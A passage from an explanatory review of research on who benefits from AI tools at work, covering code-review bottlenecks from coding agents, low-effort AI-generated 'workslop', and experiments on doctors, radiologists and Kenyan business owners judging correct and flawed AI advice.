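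Some of the conflict may not be real, because the differences between groups at Microsoft were uncertain and the GitHub data had no random assignment. The evidence is consistent with large gains for newer developers on small suggestions and larger gains for experienced developers when the work requires planning and judgement. However, no study here tested both groups on both kinds of work.

### Did whole programs make judgement more valuable?

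There is good reason to expect that they did. With autocomplete, a programmer makes most of the decisions and checks each suggestion as it arrives. An agent makes many decisions before anyone sees the result, such as where to store data, what to do if a payment fails and which parts of an existing program to change. The programmer then has to find any bad decisions among the good ones, often in code that runs without an error message.

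Differences in checking ability that barely affect a single decision can add up over a whole program. Suppose an agent makes 20 independent decisions and gets each one right 98% of the time. A hypothetical novice catches and corrects 20% of its errors, and an expert 80%. Each decision then ends up right 98.4% of the time with the novice and 99.6% with the expert. But all 20 are right only 72% of the time with the novice, compared with 92% with the expert.

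If the agent made a tenth as many errors, those figures would rise to 97% and 99%, and the expert's advantage would nearly disappear. But people also give better agents bigger tasks. With ten times as many decisions, the figures would fall back to 73% and 92%.

In real programs, failing to spot errors can matter less, because automatic tests catch some errors regardless of the programmer's skill, many errors do little harm, and a novice can ask a second AI to look for problems. Experts may also gain from agents for reasons other than finding errors, such as knowing what to build and how to describe it. Sarkar's results fit this explanation at least as well as the one based on checking, since experienced users accepted more code and were more likely to start with a plan. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give novices and experts the same agent-written programs, some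 with known errors, and record which errors each group finds.

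## What happens to the gain when colleagues must review the work?

Studies of individual programmers mostly measure how fast they write or submit code. At many companies, a colleague then has to review the code before customers can use it, just as a manager may have to approve a report before it goes to a client. If AI lets people write more than their colleagues can check, a review bottleneck forms, and the employer gets only part of the writers' gain.

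### More code at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed software work at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Their data came from Jellyfish, a company that tracks engineering teams' activity, and covered both the code people wrote and the tasks their teams finished. They analysed adoption as a staggered rollout because firms started using AI tools at different times. This was partly because security approval, legal approval and pilot projects took longer at some firms.

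Chen and Stratton found that coding agents led to 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. They measured finished work by the tasks that teams completed and put into use, and by the whole projects they completed. Finished work rose only slightly, and chance could explain the rise. Their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%, so there could still be a useful gain, but one much smaller than the increase in code.

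Teams might have finished a similar number of larger tasks. To test this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no evidence that the average predicted time had changed.

After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of submissions needed revisions, and reviewers wrote more comments. Chen and Stratton conclude that review held back finished work. In their model, AI affects both how fast code is written and how good it is, so reviewers can face more submissions and more work on each one. If 23% more pull requests arrive and each takes, say, 10% longer to review, reviewers need about 35% more time.

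### How one company kept up

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The company reached the goal after ten months. By April 2026, the total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

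| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares imply that about 11 of every 100 pull requests in early 2025 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some reviewers who approved without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

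He and colleagues also compared pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written with others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance and drew about 9% more comments. They did not go through more rounds of revision, although Chen and Stratton found more revisions across their larger group of firms.

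The company therefore avoided much of the bottleneck by having people check less. The share of changes it later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But security holes and hard-to-maintain code don't always lead to reversals, so some problems may appear later.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) found in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* that after open-source projects adopted coding agents, warnings from automated code analysis rose by about 18% and code complexity by about 35%. Projects that already used AI coding tools had these problems with almost no lasting increase in development speed. However, complexity in those projects was already unusually high two months before they adopted agents, so the agents may not explain all of the increase.

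### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through several stages of production, up to the release of a new software version. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

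| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The effects of the three kinds of tool add up to an increase of about 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. The 30% includes no effect from autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits still rise by about 145%, so the gain is still much smaller for releases than for commits.

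Here too, developers may have turned to AI when they had more work to do. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by looking at developers who adopted Docker, a software-packaging tool that does not use AI. These developers made 23% more commits in the long run, so busy periods could account for some of the AI effect but probably not most of it.

Counting releases can also understate what developers achieve. A project that publishes a new version every month would show no increase in releases even if each version contained twice as many improvements.

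### Why a fixed stage limits the gain

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as reviewing the code. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one of these inputs can replace the other. At zero, they are needed in fixed proportions, like wheels and frames for bicycles. The estimate of 0.25 is close to that, so extra code is of little use without extra human effort.

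A simplified example with equal weights on the two inputs (Demirer and colleagues estimate unequal ones) shows how strong this limit is. Let A be the amount of code and R the amount of human review, both relative to their levels before AI. With an elasticity σ, economists often write output as

output = (½·A^ρ + ½·R^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This is a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3, which gives

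output = (½·A⁻³ + ½·R⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI multiplies the amount of code by 2.8 and review stays fixed, output rises by about 24%:

(½ × 2.8⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

As A grows without limit, the first term disappears and output approaches (½)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26. If the amount of review stays the same, output therefore can't rise by more than 26%, however much code the AI writes. Doubling the code from 2.8 to 5.6 times its original level would add less than two percentage points. Doubling the amount of review instead would raise output to about 2.3 times its original level.

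Demirer and colleagues estimate the weights at 0.75 for the previous stage's output and 0.25 for human effort. With those weights, the same increase in code raises output at the next stage by 52%, and no increase in code could raise it by more than 59%. But code has to pass through five such stages to become a release, so even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

These numbers are rough. Demirer and colleagues chose the two values that best fit the results for autocomplete, assumed both were the same at every stage, and call the exercise suggestive. With these values, the model greatly underestimates how much agents increase pull requests, probably because agents help with later stages as well as writing code. The model also holds human effort fixed, whereas a company can move people from writing to reviewing.

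### How much of the bottleneck is checking?

The elasticity of 0.25 does not measure checking alone, because human effort in the model also includes design decisions and coordination. Much of the gain disappears before a colleague sees the code. With agents that work alongside the developer, lines of code rise to 8.4 times their earlier level, but commits rise to only 2.1 times. AI's wordier code may explain some of that difference, and developers may discard some of what the agents write. Review by colleagues can affect only what happens after a developer submits a pull request. Between that stage and release, the increase shrinks from 65% to 20%.

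Even in that later part, something other than a shortage of reviewers may limit the gain. Jellyfish, writing about a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's study, points out that many teams spend their time working out what customers need, agreeing on designs and waiting for other teams. Some also keep AI away from their most important products and use it on old bugs. Demirer told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity* that some of the remaining work involves technical tasks that AI does badly, and that companies still use workflows designed before AI.

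Jellyfish also suggests that engineers may spend the time they save on more thorough reviews, which could make reviews longer and add comments. The evidence from He and colleagues' company fits a real shortage of reviewing time better. Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests, the typical reviewer commented on no more of them than before, and reviews with comments never returned to their earlier speed.

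Automated checks can also hold code back. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports figures from CircleCI, whose service builds and tests software. Automated runs rose by 59%, but the median team added 7% fewer changes to the main version of its software. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. Finding the faults took little effort because the checks were automated, but teams still had to fix them.

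Better checking would not help if customers don't want more software. Demirer and colleagues report that monthly releases of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 before new coding agents arrived in 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings increased from 79% to 86%. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may have had no time for them.

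There is therefore good evidence that checking helps explain the loss at the review stage, but nobody has measured how much of the total loss it causes. A company that hired more reviewers without changing how it plans and releases software might gain little.

### Polished work that colleagues have to fix

Outside software, work often gets no formal review, so the person who receives a document discovers the problems. Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University use the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports a survey of 1,150 desk workers in the United States. In the previous month, 40% had received workslop, and 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time. Recipients said each case took almost two hours to deal with. BetterUp estimates the cost at $186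 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for an organisation with 10,000 people.

These figures depend on people's memories and on their guesses about which work came from AI. BetterUp also sells services to companies that want to improve how their employees work. Collins, in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, objects that the survey estimates the cost but doesn't establish what colleagues would have sent without AI. People who send careless AI work might have sent careless work of their own. The survey also counts bad AI work that people noticed but not good AI work that helped them.

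Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp researcher, supported this objection when he told AB magazine that dealing with a case of workslop took only about 20 minutes longer than it would have if the sender had not used AI. If the cost is proportional to the time spent, AI is responsible for about $32 of the $186 a month, and about $1.5 million of the $9 million a year. These estimates could be too low, however, because AI also makes it easy to send documents that nobody would otherwise have written.

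Other surveys suggest the problem is real, though its size is uncertain. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, a 2026 survey of workers, 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI moving work from senders to recipients. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* cites a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, more than a quarter of whom said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time spent on mundane tasks. Many also reported greater efficiency. Both could happen in the same office if the time some people save on writing is lost by the colleagues who have to read the results.

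### Why senders skip the check

Suppose the sender of a report could check it in 20 minutes, and that this would save each of five readers 10 minutes. Skipping the check saves the sender 20 minutes but adds 50 minutes of work for the readers. Even a sender who is good at checking may skip it, because other people do most of the extra work.

Fahn and Li, economists who study organisations, argue that AI has made poor work harder to spot. Length, polish and coherence used to be rough signs that someone had put effort into a document. AI can now produce all three with little human effort, so a manager has to examine the claims to find out whether the work is any good. Fahn and Li call this burden an "evaluation tax". Employers usually reward visible output, such as finished reports and slides, and rarely notice time spent checking, so people check too little.

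Readers who are told that a document came from AI know to check it, but they still have to do the checking. One respondent in the co-worker survey objected to colleagues who send AI-generated work with a request to verify it, saying "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!"

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) presents a formal version of the argument. In the model, an employer sees whether work succeeds but not how carefully someone did it. AI greatly reduces the effort needed for adequate work, but reduces the effort needed for careful work by less. The employer then has to pay workers more to make care worthwhile for them.

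Suppose successful work is worth 20 to the employer. Careful work always succeeds and takes effort worth 3 to the worker, while careless work succeeds 80% of the time and takes effort worth 2. If the employer pays only for success, care raises the worker's chance of being paid by 20 percentage points but takes extra effort worth 1. The payment must therefore be at least 5 to make care worthwhile (0.2 × 5 = 1). At a payment of 5, the employer keeps 15 and the worker is left with 2 after effort.

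Now suppose AI reduces the effort of careful work to 2 and of careless work to 0.5. Careful work now takes 1.5 more effort than careless work, so the payment has to rise to 7.5, which leaves the employer with 12.5. If the worker could get 1 from another job, the employer does better by paying a flat wage of 1.5 and accepting careless work, which yields 0.8 × 20 − 1.5 = 14.5. The employer now earns 14.5 instead of 15 and the worker is left with 1 instead of 2, so both are worse off even though AI has made careful and careless work easier.

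The result depends on AI helping careless work more than careful work. A tool that made checking much easier could have the opposite effect. Employers can also change what they observe and reward. Fahn and Li recommend that they promote people for catching errors, and that they agree on specifications and tests before the AI starts work. Both approaches should work better for software than for strategic advice, where it is harder to define a correct answer in advance.

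### Who gains and who pays inside a firm

The person who uses AI to write gains first, by finishing sooner or getting credit for more work. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests increased by a similar amount for junior and senior engineers after people adopted AI, and most for managers, who may have returned to writing code. Reviewers had to spend time checking this work. Experienced employees may do much of the extra work, since He and colleagues cite research in which AI-assisted code left more maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. Managers can face the same problem with written work. Fortune (2025) reports that some told the workslop researchers they had redone an employee's project themselves.

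The employer gains only if the additional work is worth more than the cost of the reviewing and the tools. At He and colleagues' company, spending on the coding agent Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Agents also produced no clear saving on staff at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. Their estimates rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9%, but are less precise for engineers.

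The extra work for reviewers affects how to read the evidence that novices gain most. In customer support, workers dealt directly with customers, so a faster reply usually created no work for a reviewer. But in the Microsoft trial, coworkers had to approve the additional pull requests, and the main results did not subtract the time this took. Suppose AI saves a junior developer four hours on a feature but makes a senior colleague spend two more hours reviewing it. If the senior colleague's time costs twice as much, the company gains nothing, though a study of the junior developer alone would show a large benefit.

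A person who checks AI output poorly can therefore gain a lot from AI if a colleague finds the errors. Someone who uses the same tool without such a colleague has to find the errors alone or accept the consequences.

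## Is it checking ability, or something else, that explains who gains?

The field studies compared novices with experts, or people with low and high past output. None measured how well each person finds errors in AI output, so they cannot isolate the effect of checking. Experiments with doctors and online volunteers come closer to doing so. They show that wrong AI advice does harm and that people differ in how they respond to it. But they have not shown that, among equally skilled people, those better at finding errors gain more from AI.

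### A discredited study of scientists

For about six months, one paper seemed to show something very similar. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing new materials. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, and the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third barely gained. Toner-Rodgers attributed the difference to judgement. The best scientists could supposedly tell which of the AI's suggestions were promising, while others wasted time testing poor ones.

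The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor had praised the paper but came to doubt it and took their concerns to the university. In May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public circulation and said that the author was no longer at the university. It did not publish the details of the review, citing student privacy.

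The paper's figures are therefore not evidence about who gains from AI, in either direction. Articles from late 2024 and early 2025 often relied on them, so a claim from that period that AI rewards good judgement may be based on these figures alone.

### What a direct test needs

A direct test would use a separate set of tasks to measure each of three things about a person: how well they do without AI, how well they tell right AI output from wrong, and how much they gain from using AI. Researchers could then compare the gains of people who are equally skilled without AI but differ in how well they find errors in its output.

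Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, showed why unaided error and gain must be measured on separate cases. They studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring 0.36 points more improvement when they measured both on the same cases, but no clear relationship remained when they used different cases. The first result came from luck, which can cause the same problem when researchers group customer support workers by their recent performance.

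The AI's errors also have to vary at random, because its natural mistakes may fall mostly on hard cases, where people would do worse anyway. Researchers can avoid this by planting errors, so that some people see right advice and others see wrong advice on the same case. But if they plant too many, participants may stop trusting the tool. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which studied emergency decisions, each of 35 clinicians saw nine right recommendations and three wrong ones. The researchers chose this mix to get enough errors to study without making the clinicians distrustful.

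Experiments often have only some of these parts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted errors in an AI's plans for writing tasks to see whether people would notice them. By design, nobody did the tasks without AI, so the experiment can measure how well people detect errors but not how much they gain from AI.

### Good checkers and suspicious people

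People can reject a wrong answer because they recognise that it is wrong, or because they distrust everything the AI produces. Let a be the share of right AI answers that a person accepts, and b the share of wrong ones. If the person is right with probability q after rejecting the AI's answer, the two quantities in the earlier formula for accuracy with AI become

h = a + (1 − a)·q

r = (1 − b)·q

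The difference a − b measures how well the person tells right answers from wrong ones. The table compares three hypothetical people who, working alone, are each right 60% of the time (q = 0.6).

| Person | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 90% | 78% | 42% |
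| Suspicious | 40% | 40% | 68% | 52% |
| Good checker | 90% | 40% | 84% | 60% |

In an experiment that used only wrong answers, the suspicious person and the good checker would score the same, since both accept 40% of them. Neither the trusting person nor the suspicious one can tell right answers from wrong, but the trusting person does better with the accurate AI and worse with the inaccurate one. Only the good checker does well with both, though with the inaccurate AI that means breaking even. Real workers can differ a lot in trust and very little in discernment, as the best and weakest customer service workers did in the Alibaba trial.

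The formula for r also contains q, so a high r doesn't prove that someone is good at finding errors. Suppose two people each reject half of the wrong answers, but one is right 60% of the time alone and the other 90%. Their r values are 0.30 and 0.45. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists had a much higher r than inexperienced ones. Some of that difference may reflect skill at reading mammograms, but nobody measured how well the radiologists read them without AI.

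### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output critically. A randomly chosen half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose suggestions had no planted errors. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points on those cases.

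According to NEJM Clinician, a medical publication, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the average probably includes some doctors who never saw the errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It does show that a training course in evaluating AI output did not prevent the harm.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating error detection from medical skill. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though part of that rise could come from seeing the question twice.

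Because every doctor committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, Chanda and colleagues could isolate the cases where the advice mattered. Doctors switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, but they also gave up a right answer 35.4% of the time when the AI was wrong. They were clearly better than chance at judging the advice, but still made many mistakes.

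They also rated whether the citations supported the AI's answer. Their responses depended heavily on that rating:

| Doctor's view of the citations | Switched when the AI was right | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 76.9% | 65.2% |
| None supports the answer | 34.0% | 8.0% |

Apparent support mostly raised trust. It made doctors much more willing to switch, whether the answer was right or wrong. The difference between the two columns is 12 points with apparent support and 26 points without it.

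That trust had some basis, since the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most doctors thought the citations supported its answer and on 65.8% of the others. But the figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions. The AI's errors were also its own, not planted by researchers, so they may have fallen on questions where doctors were already unsure. A doctor who finds an answer convincing may also be more willing to conclude that the citations support it.

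How an AI presents its answer can also affect how many of its errors people accept. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time with the single diagnosis and 30% of the time with the reasoning. With the list, they gave the wrong diagnosis that the AI had ranked first 63% to 80% of the time.

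Random assignment makes large differences in skill between the groups unlikely. But the AI made different errors in each format, and with only 20 cases, a few errors that were easy to accept could account for much of the gap. Still, the result is a reason not to treat error detection as a fixed trait, since a radiologist who checks a single diagnosis well may check a list of them badly.

### Repairing bad advice

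People can also benefit from advice they fail to recognise as bad. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When they applied it to the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but not in complex cases. They then gave 228 critical care doctors up to six complex cases each, for which a panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment.

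Doctors who saw a single treatment recommended by the AI chose an optimal one 56.3% of the time. Had they always followed the AI, they would have done so only 31.8% of the time. Doctors without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, but chance could explain the difference between the two groups, so the result does not establish that the advice helped. The main finding is that poor advice did not make these doctors' choices worse.

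Seeing a recommendation raised the share of doctors who chose exactly that treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor, so they did not avoid the damage by rejecting bad recommendations. But many doctors who saw poor advice chose a treatment one step away from it, such as slightly more fluid, and those choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. A few doctors wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

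Sivaraman and colleagues found that doctors who saw a list of treatments to avoid chose optimally only 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw one recommendation. They had expected the less prescriptive advice to encourage independent thinking. An experiment that records only whether people accept or reject AI output would miss corrections like those the single recommendation allowed.

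### Does experience predict who benefits?

The largest experiment on radiologists gives little reason to expect that checking ability explains who gains from AI assistance. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's own estimates. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, judged by agreement with a panel of five experts. This experiment is a much firmer basis for conclusions than the 38 cases from one clinician that Huang and colleagues used to illustrate their model.

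Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates moved about 18% closer to them but did not become more accurate on average. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was uncertain. If the radiologists had combined their own information with the AI's optimally, they would have outperformed both the AI and most of their colleagues.

Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same image. A hypothetical case shows why the second mistake does harm. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The AI has seen the same shadow, and its estimate would double the odds if it were independent evidence. But the radiologist has already taken most of that evidence into account,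 so the AI's estimate should raise the odds by only a fifth:

correct odds = 2/3 × 1.2 = 0.8, a 44% chance of disease

odds with double counting = 2/3 × 2 ≈ 1.33, a 57% chance of disease

The radiologist would now diagnose a disease that is probably absent. The radiologist could make this mistake without missing any error by the AI. Using an AI's estimate well involves knowing what it adds to the information you already have, as well as whether it is right.

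Yu and colleagues used data from the same experiment to look for traits that predict who benefits from AI. The effects varied widely, with AI improving some radiologists' estimates and worsening others'. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict the benefit, separately or together. Unaided accuracy did not reliably predict it either, though radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remained more accurate with it.

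This seems to conflict with the mammogram experiment, in which experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better. Both results can be true if serious errors are rare, as they were in the X-ray data. There, 371 of the AI's estimates shown to radiologists were off by more than 80 points on a 100-point scale, while 176,130 were off by less than 20. The estimates that were far off increased radiologists' own errors by 16.8 points on average, and the closer ones reduced them by 0.7. Skill at resisting large errors would help in those 371 assessments but would barely change a radiologist's average error. In the main set of mammograms, by contrast, 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

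Smaller studies cannot answer this question. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* included 42 intermediate and senior doctors and found that benefit did not differ significantly by seniority, but the researchers warn that a sample this small could easily miss a difference.

### Knowing how good you are

A different trait, calibration, has better evidence. People are well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that they are right 70% of the time when they feel 70% sure. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested whether calibration affects how much people gain from AI. They asked 732 online participants to judge the chance that people in 160 photographs were over 21. A randomly chosen 493 also saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. Their unaided answers on the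 other half provided a separate measure of ability and calibration, which is one of the main requirements of a direct test.

They counted a judgement as right if it put more than 50% on the correct side. Someone who gives a 20% chance of being over 21 is 80% confident that the person is younger. For each participant,

calibration = −|average confidence − accuracy|

so zero is perfect and a larger gap in either direction is worse. About 80% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

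The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People one standard deviation higher in ability gained about 2.2 points less than equally well-calibrated people, while those one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 1.4 points more than people of equal ability. The estimates imply a gain of nearly 10 points for someone low in ability but well calibrated, and less than 3 for someone high in ability but poorly calibrated.

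The AI was better at the task than 94% of people working alone, and 68% of those who saw its estimates would have done better by copying them. The mistake that hurt performance most was therefore ignoring good advice. Overconfident people were especially disadvantaged when the AI was right, and underconfident people were when it was wrong.

Calibration measured this way differs from checking ability. Someone who feels 65% sure about every photograph and is right about 65% of them has a perfect calibration score but can't tell which answers are wrong. That person knows in general when to rely on a better judge, but can't spot that judge's mistakes.

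Caplin and colleagues also estimated what would happen if everyone were perfectly calibrated. The gap between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles of predicted accuracy was 5.8 points without AI and 3.9 with it. With perfect calibration as well, it would have been 2.3, because the least able people were also among the worst calibrated. The 2.3 figure is a projection from the statistical model, since nobody in the experiment was trained in calibration.

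In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), who also worked on the original study, looked for the same pattern among the 227 radiologists. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 points more accuracy. This difference is small, but the average gain was also only 0.5 points. Less accurate radiologists gained more when Martin accounted for calibration, but this link was weaker without that adjustment.

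The calibration result is fragile. It could plausibly be due to chance if the analysis uses only the largest of the three groups of radiologists, or a finer measure that compares confidence with accuracy within ten bands. Nobody randomly assigned calibration in either study, so well-calibrated people may differ in other ways that help them use AI. The radiology papers also use the same dataset, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

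People can misjudge how much AI helps them, as well as their own ability. The experienced programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks too. AI reduced mental effort on 17 of 24 tasks but made people slower on five, including naming the colour that results from mixing white and black. People who judge AI by how easy the work feels could keep using it for tasks like these without noticing the lost time.

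### Explanations that compete with checking ability

Experts may gain less because they have less room to improve, which would be enough to explain why AI narrowed the performance gap between weaker and stronger workers in customer support. If this fully explained every case, the weakest people would gain most even from an AI that often makes hidden errors. But *AI and jobs* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT lowered scores on a mathematics task, particularly among low-ability participants who struggled to identify its wrong answers. These participants had the most room to improve and still ended up worse off, as did the weaker small-business owners in Kenya.

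A tool can also narrow the gap by passing on what experts do, as the first customer support assistant may have done. If this is how the tool helps, an assistant that learned from the best workers should narrow the gap more than one that learned from average workers, even if both make equally many errors. A difference in checking ability gives no reason to expect that. If the tool passes on what experts do, people should also keep some of their gain when it is unavailable, which fits what happened when the customer support assistant broke down.

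Experts may instead be better at asking for what they need and at choosing tasks that suit the AI. If so, their advantage should disappear when everyone receives the same output. In the photograph and X-ray experiments, participants did not write instructions or choose their cases, yet they still differed in how much they gained, so skill in asking cannot explain those differences. It could well explain who gains from coding agents, because experienced programmers more often began by asking for a plan or an explanation. Researchers could separate skill in asking from skill in checking by having novices check output that experts had requested, and experts check output that novices had requested.

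Failing to notice errors hurts people only when the AI is wrong, but overconfidence also hurts them when the AI is right, because it leads them to overrule correct answers. If confidence explains who gains, telling people how accurate they are should increase their gain even if they become no better at spotting errors. Caplin and colleagues cite evidence that training can improve calibration, the match between people's confidence and their accuracy, sometimes in less than an hour. Whether such training would also increase the gain from AI is an open question.

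If incentives explain who gains, the same person should check more carefully, and gain more, when they have more to lose from mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues randomly varied whether some of their radiologists had a financial incentive to be accurate, and the incentive made no significant difference to the results. The radiologists were about as accurate as those who had originally diagnosed the same patients, so they were probably already making a normal effort. The finding is less relevant to workplaces that pay for speed, where the models of checking predict the most damage.

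Finally, some people may gain more because they use AI more. If so, people who use it equally often for the same work should gain equally. At Alibaba, the lowest-rated workers used the assistant about twice as often as the highest-rated, which could account for part of their larger gain. But the difference in use cannot explain why the highest-rated workers' ratings fell, unless using the assistant made their work worse.

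Comparing people who use AI equally often could miss part of the effect of checking ability, because some people may avoid the tool precisely because they cannot check its output. Randomly assigning how much people use AI would solve this problem. The photograph experiment came close, since everyone with access saw the AI's estimate for the same number of photographs, but its participants were judging faces and had no finished piece of work to check.

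## What happens when the user knows little about the subject?

Radiologists, consultants and programmers know at least something about the work that AI helps them with. Many other people turn to AI because they have a medical, legal or business problem and nobody to ask. They may get a bad result because they leave out a fact the AI needs, misunderstand the answer, miss an error in it, or fail to act on good advice. Only missing an error is a failure to check, so a bad result doesn't prove that they checked poorly.

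### Business advice in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested an AI business adviser with 640 small-business owners in Kenya in 2023. They gave 322 randomly chosen owners access to the adviser, which ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. The average owner was 26, about half had finished college, and two-thirds worked in food, clothing or farming. The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the rollout and four times afterwards, and combined their weekly and monthly revenue and profit into a single score.

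The adviser had no clear effect on average. But among owners whose businesses had been in the weaker half before the trial, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those without it. In the stronger half, those with the adviser did over 15% better. After adjustment for the number of comparisons, the loss in the weaker half and the difference between the halves are statistically significant at the 5% level, but the gain in the stronger half is not. Each half had its own control group, so weak businesses recovering after a few bad months do not explain the results.

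Weaker and stronger owners asked about similar things. One coffee seller, for example, asked how to politely refuse credit to customers who might not pay. The share of questions on each of ten topics differed by less than 2.5 percentage points between the two groups. They also received similar advice. Otis and colleagues conclude that the difference in results came from which advice the owners put into practice. Familiarity with AI does not seem to explain the difference, because owners who already used ChatGPT every week did not gain clearly more or less than the others.

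Otis and colleagues suggest that the adviser produced both good and bad ideas. In their example, a general price cut lowers a business's performance, while renting out new gaming accessories raises it. An owner who can tell which idea suits the business will gain from the same list that harms an owner who can't.

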